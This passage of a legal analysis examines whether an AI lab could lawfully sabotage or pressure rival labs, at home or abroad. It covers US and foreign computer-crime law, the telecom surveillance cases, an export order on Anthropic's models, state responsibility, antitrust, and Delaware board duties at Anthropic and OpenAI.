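The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company monitor and defend its own systems, and those of anyone who consents in writing. But it excludes any measure that destroys, gains unauthorized access to or substantially harms someone else's system or data. Lab A could therefore block Lab C's fake accounts but couldn't break into Lab C's systems to delete what those accounts had copied. Like the DPA, the Act expires on 11 December 2026 under the same stopgap law, unless Congress extends it.

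Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have let the victim of an intrusion enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first and could not have destroyed other people's data. Congress never passed it. Critics worried that companies would blame the wrong people, since hackers often work through the computers of innocent third parties.

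Others want to revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels. The Constitution lets Congress grant them, but Congress has not done so for about two centuries. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president issue them for use outside the United States against people involved in cybercrime.

Neither proposal would give Lab A what it wants. Under Graves's bill, Lab A could have acted only against someone who had hacked it first, and Lab B hasn't. Schweikert's bill wouldn't cover Lab B's computers in California. It might cover Lab C, but the president would choose the target and would have to decide that Lab C belonged to a criminal enterprise. A company might argue that it did by making accusations like Anthropic's about fraudulent accounts.

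Companies can already disrupt hackers through the courts, which is slower but safer. In 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal court to order the disconnection of 277 internet domains that criminals were using to control a network of infected computers. Microsoft had to show a judge evidence of a legal wrong, and Lab A has no such evidence against a rival that has only trained a model.

### The phone companies and warrantless surveillance

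The closest historical case to a company breaking the law for its government began soon after the 11 September 2001 attacks. President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the court orders that federal surveillance law required. The agency needed help from phone companies, whose cables carried those communications.

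The companies had much better assurances than a remark from an official. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that the companies had received regular letters stating that the president had authorized the programme. All but one of the letters also stated that the attorney general had determined it to be lawful, and the exception cited the president's counsel instead. But the former head of Qwest, a Denver phone company, said that it had refused to hand over customers' call records because it thought doing so would be illegal.

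The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The following month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers. Its evidence included documents from Mark Klein, a retired technician who described a secret room in an AT&T building in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. Customers soon filed dozens of similar suits.

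In *Hepting v. AT&T* (2006), AT&T argued that it had acted in good faith for the government, but Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that if the allegations of dragnet surveillance were true, no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed that it was acting legally. Congress had already given phone companies a way to protect themselves, by getting a court order or a written certification that met certain conditions. As in *Socony-Vacuum*, the availability of this formal route made it harder for the company to rely on informal approval.

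In July 2008, Congress protected the companies through the FISA Amendments Act, which required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a court order or certain written assurances, or had not helped at all. The assurances had to state that the president had authorized the surveillance and that someone had determined it to be lawful. For the president's programme, the protection covered only help given between September 2001 and January 2007 to prevent terrorist attacks. Walker dismissed the suits in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

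Lab A's directors could take some comfort from this, because the phone companies paid no damages in those cases and the government that had asked for their help eventually protected them. But for two and a half years the companies faced claims that could have cost them billions of dollars, and their protection depended on a vote in Congress that could have failed.

Lab A would also have a weaker case to bring to Congress than AT&T did. AT&T did not ruin a competitor by helping the NSA, and its customers were too scattered to lobby effectively. Lab B would have money and lobbyists, and could show senators its wrecked training run. It could also argue that Congress had taken its property without compensation by cancelling its claim. That argument is stronger for a destroyed asset than for a privacy violation.

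### The order that Anthropic obeyed

The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in an order of 12 June 2026, telling the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

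US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. This helps explain the breadth of the order, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

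Anthropic complied with the order, then disputed the reason for it. It said that the way around Fable 5's safeguards was narrow, and that the ability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Commerce Department reviewed its concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

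Anthropic was in a much safer legal position than AT&T. The order concerned Anthropic's own products and required it to stop doing something, so it could obey without breaking into anyone's property or listening to anyone's calls. American customers might have complained that the order didn't require Anthropic to cut them off, but Anthropic could have answered that it had no other reliable way to comply. Contract law usually excuses a company that can't fulfill a contract without disobeying the government.

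The order also suggests that a government would rarely need Lab A to attack Lab B, because officials who thought Lab B's model was dangerous could send Lab B a similar letter. An export order limits who may use a model but doesn't forbid its developer from training the next one. It could still slow Lab B's research if many of the lab's researchers were foreign nationals.

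## What changes when the rival is abroad?

A US lab would break more laws by attacking a foreign rival than by attacking a domestic one. US hacking law still applies, other countries can prosecute too, and the rival's government might retaliate against the United States for an attack the US government didn't know about. Ordinary competition is much safer, and US antitrust law does not cover some of its effects abroad.

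Suppose Lab C is Chinese and trains its models on a large cluster in Inner Mongolia. Lab A's engineers in San Francisco break into the cluster and corrupt the software that runs it, which stops all training for three months. One engineer works from Lab A's London office, and the team sends its commands through rented servers in Frankfurt. No US official knows about the plan.

### The CFAA covers computers in other countries

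The CFAA once left it unclear whether an American who attacked a computer abroad had committed a crime. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, explains that Congress settled this in 2001 by extending the law to foreign computers that affect US commerce or communication. Lab C's cluster probably qualifies if Lab C sells the resulting models to American customers. Lab A would have a better argument that the CFAA doesn't cover the cluster if it served only the Chinese army.

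A similar question arose in 2022, when Americans volunteered to hack Russia on Ukraine's behalf. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *“Hacktivists” and the Ukraine-Russia Conflict* (2022) that the CFAA could apply to them, but found it unclear whether the Justice Department would prosecute. It also doubted that Russia would cooperate or even admit that an attack had happened.

China might also prefer to hide the loss of an important cluster, but US prosecutors could find much of their evidence in Lab A's own messages and logs. They generally have five years to bring charges, so the next administration could prosecute Lab A's directors even if the current one chooses not to. Lab C could also sue in California, since the CFAA's right to sue isn't limited to Americans.

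### Chinese, British and European offences

| Law | What it punishes | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| China, article 285 | Breaking into government, defence or advanced-technology systems | Three years |
| China, article 285, as amended | Taking data from other systems, or controlling them | Seven years |
| China, article 286 | Stopping a system from working normally | Five years, or 15 if the consequences are especially serious |
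| UK, section 3 | Impairing a computer without authority, on purpose or recklessly | Ten years |
| UK, section 3ZA | Causing or risking serious damage to people, the environment, an economy or national security | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| EU directive | Seriously hindering or interrupting a system | National law must allow at least five years if the damage is serious |

China can apply its law to people who never enter the country. Article 6 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020) treats a crime as committed in China if either the act or its result occurs there. Article 286, which is included in the UN crime office's *Database of Legislation* (UNODC), fits the attack best. The consequences would easily count as especially serious, since China's highest court and chief prosecutors set the threshold for that category at losses of 50,000 yuan,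 or about $7,000, in a 2011 interpretation (translated by DigiChina).

British law applies because one engineer was in London. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers the attack, even if the impairment was only temporary. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, including damage to the economy or national security "of any country", and so of China. Prosecutors might struggle to show that three lost months at one company damaged China's economy, but they wouldn't need to for a section 3 charge.

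The Frankfurt servers give Germany a claim as well. The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to punish intentional interference with information systems and to be able to punish companies that benefit from such attacks. Besides fines, penalties may include closing the offices used for the crime and banning the company from doing business. For a lab with European customers, a ban could cost far more than the fine.

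### Extradition and arrest while travelling

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Lab A's directors would be fairly safe from Chinese prosecutors while in the United States. They would be less safe from prosecutors in Britain or Germany, which both have treaties with the United States. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, which sabotage clearly is, and the United States extradites its own citizens. The Secretary of State could still refuse to hand the directors over.

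Travel would be riskier for the company's directors, because China has extradition treaties with dozens of countries, including Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. European countries would probably be reluctant to send anyone to China after *Liu v. Poland* (2022), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against an extradition because of the risk of ill-treatment in Chinese prisons. Thailand is not bound by that ruling, so a director travelling there could not rely on it.

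Canada's arrest of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, shows how long an extradition case can last. Canadian police detained her at Vancouver airport in December 2018 because the United States wanted to try her for bank fraud connected with sanctions on Iran. She fought extradition for almost three years before a deal with US prosecutors let her go home. Days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and it released them when she went free.

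Lab A's employees could face similar treatment if they were in China on business or visiting family, even if they had never heard of the attack.

### Seized assets and lost business

Under a 2021 law against foreign sanctions, China could freeze Lab A's property and forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. That might not hurt Lab A much directly, because Anthropic and OpenAI already don't offer their services in China. Its suppliers have more to lose. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American company. A chipmaker or cloud provider that feared similar treatment might stop working with Lab A.

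Lab C could also win damages in a Chinese court and try to collect them in California. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million against Robinson Helicopter, an American manufacturer, over a crash in China. California's statute on foreign judgments covers compensation but not fines, so the Chinese government couldn't use it to collect a criminal penalty.

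### Is a cyberattack a military expedition?

Section 960 of the US criminal code, part of the Neutrality Act, forbids anyone in the United States from starting, funding or joining a "military or naval expedition or enterprise" against a country at peace with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 960*. The Department of Justice's *Application of the Neutrality Act to Official Government Activities* explains that Congress aimed the section at private people who might interfere with foreign policy, not at officials doing their jobs.

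Lab A is private and would certainly be interfering with foreign policy, but it probably wouldn't be mounting a military expedition under section 960. In *Wiborg v. United States* (1896), which concerned a ship that carried armed men to fight Spanish rule in Cuba, the Supreme Court described an expedition as a journey by people with "the position or character of soldiers". Lab A's engineers would carry out the attack from their desks. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that anyone had applied section 960 to hacking, and thought a purely digital attack was unlikely to violate it unless the attack helped prepare a conventional one. A court could still revisit the definition in *Wiborg*.

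Section 956 is more dangerous for Lab A. It carries up to 25 years in prison for conspiring to damage a foreign government's property, or a public utility, in a country at peace with the United States. *The Neutrality Act*, a paper in the US Defense Department's technical library, explains that two countries are at peace if there is no declared war and no "open and notorious" military action between them. The directors would face a much longer sentence if the Chinese state owned the cluster, or if they planned to stop it by disabling the local power grid.

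### Bargaining with a foreign government

Lab A might prefer to make a deal with Beijing. It could offer to slow its own research and lobby Washington for weaker chip controls if the Chinese government restrained Lab C. Its executives would then have to consider the Logan Act, a 1799 law against private diplomacy that carries up to three years in prison.

According to the Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020), prosecutors must prove that a US citizen communicated with a foreign government without US authority, intending either to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. Lab A's offer seems to fit, because the two governments are openly in dispute over chips and AI. A speech or newspaper article would not normally count, since the communication has to be with the foreign government.

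The practical risk of prosecution under the Logan Act is small. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* found only two prosecutions, both in the 19th century, and neither led to a conviction. A federal judge suggested in 1964 that the law might be too vague to be constitutional, but the Justice Department still considers it enforceable.

Lab A could avoid the problem by getting permission, which the department says can be informal. An invitation to join an official mission can be enough. In September 2026, executives including Sam Altman were expected at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). An executive who discussed AI safety with Xi there would be hard to prosecute, but the invitation wouldn't cover a private deal in Beijing the following month.

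The Logan Act also lets citizens ask a foreign government for redress if it or its subjects have injured them. Lab A could therefore complain to Beijing that Lab C had used fake accounts to copy its model.

Export controls and sanctions could apply to both the attack and the deal. US rules restrict some software for delivering and controlling hacking tools, so Lab A might need a licence to install such software on a server in China. It might also need one to offer Lab C advanced technology in exchange for stopping. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had threatened sanctions over Chinese companies' distillation of American models. If the Treasury blocked all dealings with Lab C, Lab A would need the Treasury's permission to pay it to stop. Deliberately violating either set of rules can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

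### When a company's attack counts as its government's

International law mostly binds states, so the United States isn't automatically responsible for what an American company does. The main rules on state responsibility are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, describes how those rules apply to hacking.

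A private attack counts as a state's own if the attackers acted on that state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Most courts and scholars take control to mean effective control of the particular operation, including the power to stop it. That test comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), an International Court of Justice case about American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' abuses merely because it had financed, trained and armed them.

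Some lawyers favour a looser test, called overall control, under which a state is responsible for an organised armed group that it both supports and helps to direct. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that states have accepted this test for hacking. They add that encouraging, paying or tolerating hackers is not enough to make a state responsible for what they do. A defence contract with Lab A would not, by itself, make the United States responsible for the attack on Lab C.

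These rules give Lab A and its government conflicting interests. Lab A's defence in an American court is strongest if NSA officers choose the target and approve each step, but those facts would also make the United States responsible to China.

A state can also adopt an attack afterwards. If the president announced that the United States had shut down Lab C's cluster and took responsibility for it, the attack would retroactively become an act of the United States. Praising Lab A for the attack would not be enough. Some experts think a state might also adopt an attack by using its own cyber forces to keep others from stopping it.

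### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

The United States could be responsible for failing to act even if it had no part in the attack. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships from mines in Albanian waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them.

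Governments disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace. Coco told ITPro, in *Counting the consequences of cyber attacks*, that a country might be responsible for hackers it didn't sponsor if it failed to take proper care to prevent their attack. In the example, the US government didn't know about the plan, so it probably didn't breach any such duty. A breach would be more likely if the FBI had discovered the plan and done nothing. China could also ask Germany to shut down the Frankfurt servers, and Germany might be in breach if it refused.

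### What the injured state may do in return

If the United States were responsible, China could take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally violate international law but are lawful as a response to another state's violation. For example, it might suspend the landing rights that an aviation treaty gives American airlines. Under the International Law Commission's articles, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state stop and repair the harm. China would normally first have to demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it could take urgent steps to protect its rights.

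The rival's home state could always respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists China among the countries that have been cautious about applying the law of countermeasures to cyber operations. China might abandon that caution after an attack on one of its own leading labs.

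The United States could try to justify the attack by pleading necessity. A state, like a defendant in an American court, must show that the danger was grave and imminent and that there was no other way to avert it. The state loses the defence if it contributed to the danger, and China would say that American companies had started the race.

### If Beijing wrongly blames Washington

China might well conclude that the US government was behind the attack. Lab A's competitors sell AI to the US military, the administration has tried to slow Chinese AI with export controls, and only a few organisations could disable a guarded cluster. NPR reports that China had already accused the US of using a "Cold War playbook" against Chinese AI. If Lab A's agents chose their own methods, investigators would also have trouble telling whose orders the agents were following. Chen and colleagues warn that automated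 attacks can hide the human decisions behind them.

*Scenario 21* analyses a similar mistake. One country disables another's power grid and leaves false clues that implicate a third, which the victim then attacks. CCDCOE concludes that the victim has broken international law even though its mistake was honest. China would therefore be legally responsible if it retaliated against the United States over a purely private attack. But a tribunal could hear the case only if China agreed, and it might take years to rule.

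Retaliation could also hit companies that had nothing to do with Lab A. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Over the next few years, hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American financial companies with traffic, which many US officials saw as Iran's revenge. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks. After an attack on a training cluster, the obvious targets would be American data centres, including those of labs that had opposed the attack.

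The U.S. and Chinese governments have had little practice reassuring each other about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks and held another AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Stan reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards earlier that year without signing anything.

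The danger of retaliation would give the US government a strong reason to prosecute Lab A's directors, because a public trial would be one of the few convincing ways to show the Chinese government that they had acted alone. The directors therefore could not safely rely on the Justice Department's possible reluctance to bring such cases.

### When US antitrust law protects a foreign rival

Lab A could try to keep customers away from Lab C through exclusive contracts, below-cost prices or a boycott with other labs. Whether the Sherman Act applies depends mainly on where the harm occurs.

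The Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was meant to have a substantial effect in the United States and did. The Court once read the Act much more narrowly. In *American Banana v. United Fruit* (1909), an American company sued United Fruit, a larger competitor, for allegedly getting Costa Rican soldiers to seize the American company's plantation. The Court rejected the claim because the events had happened abroad.

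The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 generally excludes trade with foreign countries, other than imports, from the Sherman Act. The Sherman Act still applies if the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce within the United States, on imports or on American exporters, and that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied these limits in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004). Vitamin makers had allegedly fixed prices around the world, and buyers from other countries sued in the United States. The Court held that they couldn't sue there if their losses were independent of the harm to American buyers. The foreign buyers then argued that the two were linked, because the cartel could keep prices high abroad only by keeping them high in the United States too. A federal appeals court rejected this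 argument in 2005, ruling that the harm in the United States had to cause the foreign losses more directly.

| What Lab A does | Who wants to sue | Does the Sherman Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays American cloud companies not to offer Lab C's models | Lab C or American customers | Yes |
| Pays Indonesian cloud companies not to offer them in Indonesia | Lab C or Indonesian customers | Probably not |
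| Shuts Lab C out worldwide, so prices rise everywhere | American customers | Yes |
| The same | Indonesian customers | Probably not, after *Empagran* |

The plaintiffs would still have to prove an antitrust violation. But an American judge might not ignore Lab A's exclusion of a Chinese company, because American customers would lose a cheaper supplier whatever its nationality.

Conduct that escapes US law may still break another country's law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China, and EU law covers conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. If Lab A and Lab B agreed to keep Lab C out of Europe, the European Commission could fine both, even if they made the agreement in San Francisco.

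## Could the company's board authorize it?

Lab A's board can't lawfully authorize an attack on Lab B or Lab C, even if every director believes it would make money or save lives. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware law treats directors who knowingly break the law as disloyal to their company, even when the company profits. Lab A's directors do have wide freedom to slow its own work at the shareholders' expense, especially if Lab A is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

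### What directors owe the company

Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without studying what it was worth, and the Supreme Court of Delaware held that they had been grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

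Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors have met these duties and don't second-guess decisions made in good faith, with care and without conflicts of interest. If Lab A's directors study the evidence and spend $5 billion on a new model that fails, the rule protects them.

### Why the rule stops at knowing lawbreaking

In *Miller v. AT&T* (1974), shareholders sued over AT&T's failure to collect about $1.5 million that the Democratic National Committee owed it for services at the party's 1968 convention. The business judgment rule normally protects directors' decisions about whether to collect a debt. But the shareholders alleged that the directors had let this one go as an illegal campaign contribution. A federal appeals court applying New York law held that, if that was true, the rule would not protect the directors, even if they had meant to benefit AT&T.

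Delaware's courts reached the same result by defining good faith. In *Disney* (2006), a dispute over severance pay for the company's former president, the Supreme Court of Delaware ruled for the directors but listed acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law" as an example of bad faith. Later that year, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the court made good faith part of the duty of loyalty.

Judge Leo Strine stated the rule most plainly in *Massey Energy* (2011), writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". He reasoned that directors can't be loyal to a company by knowingly having it seek profit through illegal acts. After an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 people, shareholders had accused the company's leaders of deliberately putting profit ahead of safety law. Strine still declined to stop a merger that threatened their claims.

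Delaware's courts don't accept Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's 1982 argument that managers should break some economic regulations when the profit exceeds the penalty. The argument might appeal to Lab A's directors, who stood to gain $10 billion and pay $3 billion in the earlier example, but Easterbrook and Fischel didn't extend it to laws against violence and other inherently wrongful acts. It is less clear what the directors would owe their shareholders if the attack succeeded, because a company that ends up richer may struggle to prove a loss.

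Authorizing an illegal act is bad faith only if the directors know it is illegal. If Lab A's lawyers advise that it can legally refuse to supply Lab B, and a court later disagrees, the directors probably acted in good faith. There is no comparable doubt that a break-in is illegal, and the directors' hope that a judge would accept the necessity defence is unlikely to create any.

### Directors who avoid finding out

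Directors can also be liable for failing to monitor the company. *Stone v. Ritter* arose after AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system. The court said they would have been liable if they had utterly failed to set one up or had consciously ignored its reports.

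In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court applied this test to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. It let the shareholders' claim proceed because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety, the company's most important legal risk. A frontier lab's board would struggle to justify having no system for overseeing what the lab's agents do on other people's computers, particularly after the incidents of 2026.

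Executives have similar duties. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must watch for warning signs in their own areas and report them upwards. If Lab A's head of security learned that engineers were preparing an intrusion, keeping quiet to protect the chief executive could breach the duty of loyalty.

### Why the usual protections may fail

A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from owing damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. It can give senior officers the same protection, except against claims brought on the company's behalf, which are the usual kind after a corporate crime.

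A company can also indemnify its directors, meaning that it pays their legal costs and liabilities, but only if they acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to believe that their conduct was unlawful. Lab A's directors would fail that test if they had ordered a break-in. Until the case ends, though, the company can pay for their lawyers if the directors promise to repay the money if they lose, so the directors might fight for years at its expense.

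Directors' insurance typically excludes deliberate crimes, but the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment. A settlement reached before then may still be covered, unless California's stricter rule on wilful wrongdoing bars coverage.

### Whether a public-benefit purpose changes the answer

Lab A's directors might argue that their company exists to protect humanity and that stopping Lab B does so. A lawyer for Anthropic might be tempted to make this argument because the company's stated purpose is so broad. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

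The statute doesn't support the argument. Under section 365(a), which appears in Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 365*, directors must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct
- the public benefit named in its charter

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law lets directors of a public benefit corporation give up profit for the mission. It doesn't exempt them from other laws, and Delaware allows companies to form only for lawful purposes. Directors must also balance the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, which would include Lab B's staff and customers in an attack, although section 365 gives them no right to sue.

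One of the five goals in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". A company with that goal would struggle to present a secret crime as a way to achieve it.

### Where the purpose does give directors room

Suppose Lab A's board delays a new model for six months because the tests look bad. Even an ordinary company's directors could usually defend this as protecting its long-term value. Their case would be weaker if they said they were sacrificing that value for humanity. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the people who controlled Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to preserve its culture of public service. The judge reasoned that a for-profit company's directors can't openly reject the aim of increasing its value for shareholders.

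Directors of a public benefit corporation can give their real reason for acting. Section 365(b) protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. Lab A's board could probably meet that test if it unilaterally paused training, turned away a profitable customer or kept a dangerous model off the market.

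In July 2026, a Delaware judge applied the balancing duty to the sale of a company for the first time. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must normally seek the best price, but the judge held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that this standard doesn't fit a public benefit corporation (Cooley, 2026). In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. A public benefit corporation's directors could weigh that concern against the money.

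Anthropic could probably afford a pause. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that AI companies estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September, an average of roughly $17 billion every 90 days. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, and it could continue selling its existing models during a pause.

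The board may not want to authorize a halt. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, beyond letting in outside evaluators, although the company disclosed a training delay the following month. Section 365 permits a costly pause but will rarely force one, because the same deference protects a board that decides to keep going.

Only shareholders who own enough stock can sue over how the board balances interests. Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 367* gives the threshold for a listed company as 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's 20 November closing price of $88.91, about 22,500 shares would be enough. A claim that directors knowingly broke the law isn't really about balancing, so a much smaller shareholder could probably bring it.

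### Who could stop an illegal plan at Anthropic and OpenAI

| Body | What it controls | Could it stop an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of seven directors | Yes, through a new board majority, if it found out in time |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | Only if they opposed it |
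| OpenAI Foundation | The appointment and removal of all the business's directors | Yes, if it found out in time |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The power to halt a model's release | Only if the attack depended on a release |

None of these bodies could make the attack lawful by approving it, and Delaware courts generally don't let a majority of shareholders ratify an illegal act.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October they included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. One of the five seats was empty. The founders hold their votes through a single share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions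 as the public's. Mowshowitz thinks the founders could overrule the trust if the employees supported them.

The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, so it has less control over daily decisions. Sharma writes that under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. The board and the trust must both approve it if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose similar risks. This rule addresses one effect of the race between AI companies, but it wouldn't bring a planned break-in before the board or the trust, because the executive planning it wouldn't write a risk assessment.

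Outside investors could do little to make the trust act. Sharma reports that they can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Anyone who first bought shares in November 2026 can't qualify until late 2027. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote and so probably don't count toward the 10%.

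OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the business but appoints its whole board. In October 2025 OpenAI gave undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agreement with California lets the foundation's safety committee block a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The undertakings also require the business's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. This gives the directors even more freedom than section 365 does to accept a loss, but they still can't authorize a crime.

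The foundation may not be independent, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it's "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, which partly answers her concern.

### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a charity could have shown how far a court will go to enforce an AI lab's mission. Musk, an early donor, wanted the court to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the defendants might have had to pay the foundation as much as $150 billion.

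On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026). The jury therefore didn't need to decide OpenAI's argument that Musk's donations came with no conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also didn't decide OpenAI's complaint that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a competitor.

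The case therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's original mission has legal force. Directors can't rely on it to argue that a mission can override the law, and it doesn't stop the two attorneys general from enforcing their own agreements.

### Staff, auditors and investors

Lab A's engineers are entitled to refuse to take part in a crime. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), an oil company employee said he was fired for refusing to help fix petrol prices, and the Supreme Court of California let him sue for damages. California law also protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities or to a superior. An engineer facing ten years in prison has a strong reason to use these protections, and the first person to talk to prosecutors often gets the best deal.

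The directors couldn't count on their lawyers or auditors to keep the plan secret. Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not if the client is seeking help to commit a crime. Lawyers for a listed company must report evidence of serious violations to its senior management, and then to the board if management does nothing. Auditors who find a likely illegal act have a similar duty, which can end with a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

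A listed company generally doesn't have to disclose an undiscovered crime. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence isn't fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but half-truths can be. If Lab A told investors that it had gained its lead through better research, while knowing that it had wrecked Lab B's training run, investors could sue when the truth came out and the share price fell. If Lab B were publicly traded, it would normally have to disclose the cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was important to investors, and that disclosure could start a search for the attacker.

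### Could a small group act first?

All of these checks could come too late. Lab A's chief executive could order an intrusion on a Friday night without asking the board, and Lab B's model could be gone by Saturday. The threat of losing a lawsuit three years later might not deter someone who expects extinction before then.

Formal control rights can also have gaps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four board seats that the trust fills was vacant in early October, before the company went public. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. But a plotter would have little reason to put the plan to a vote, since any independent director could report it.

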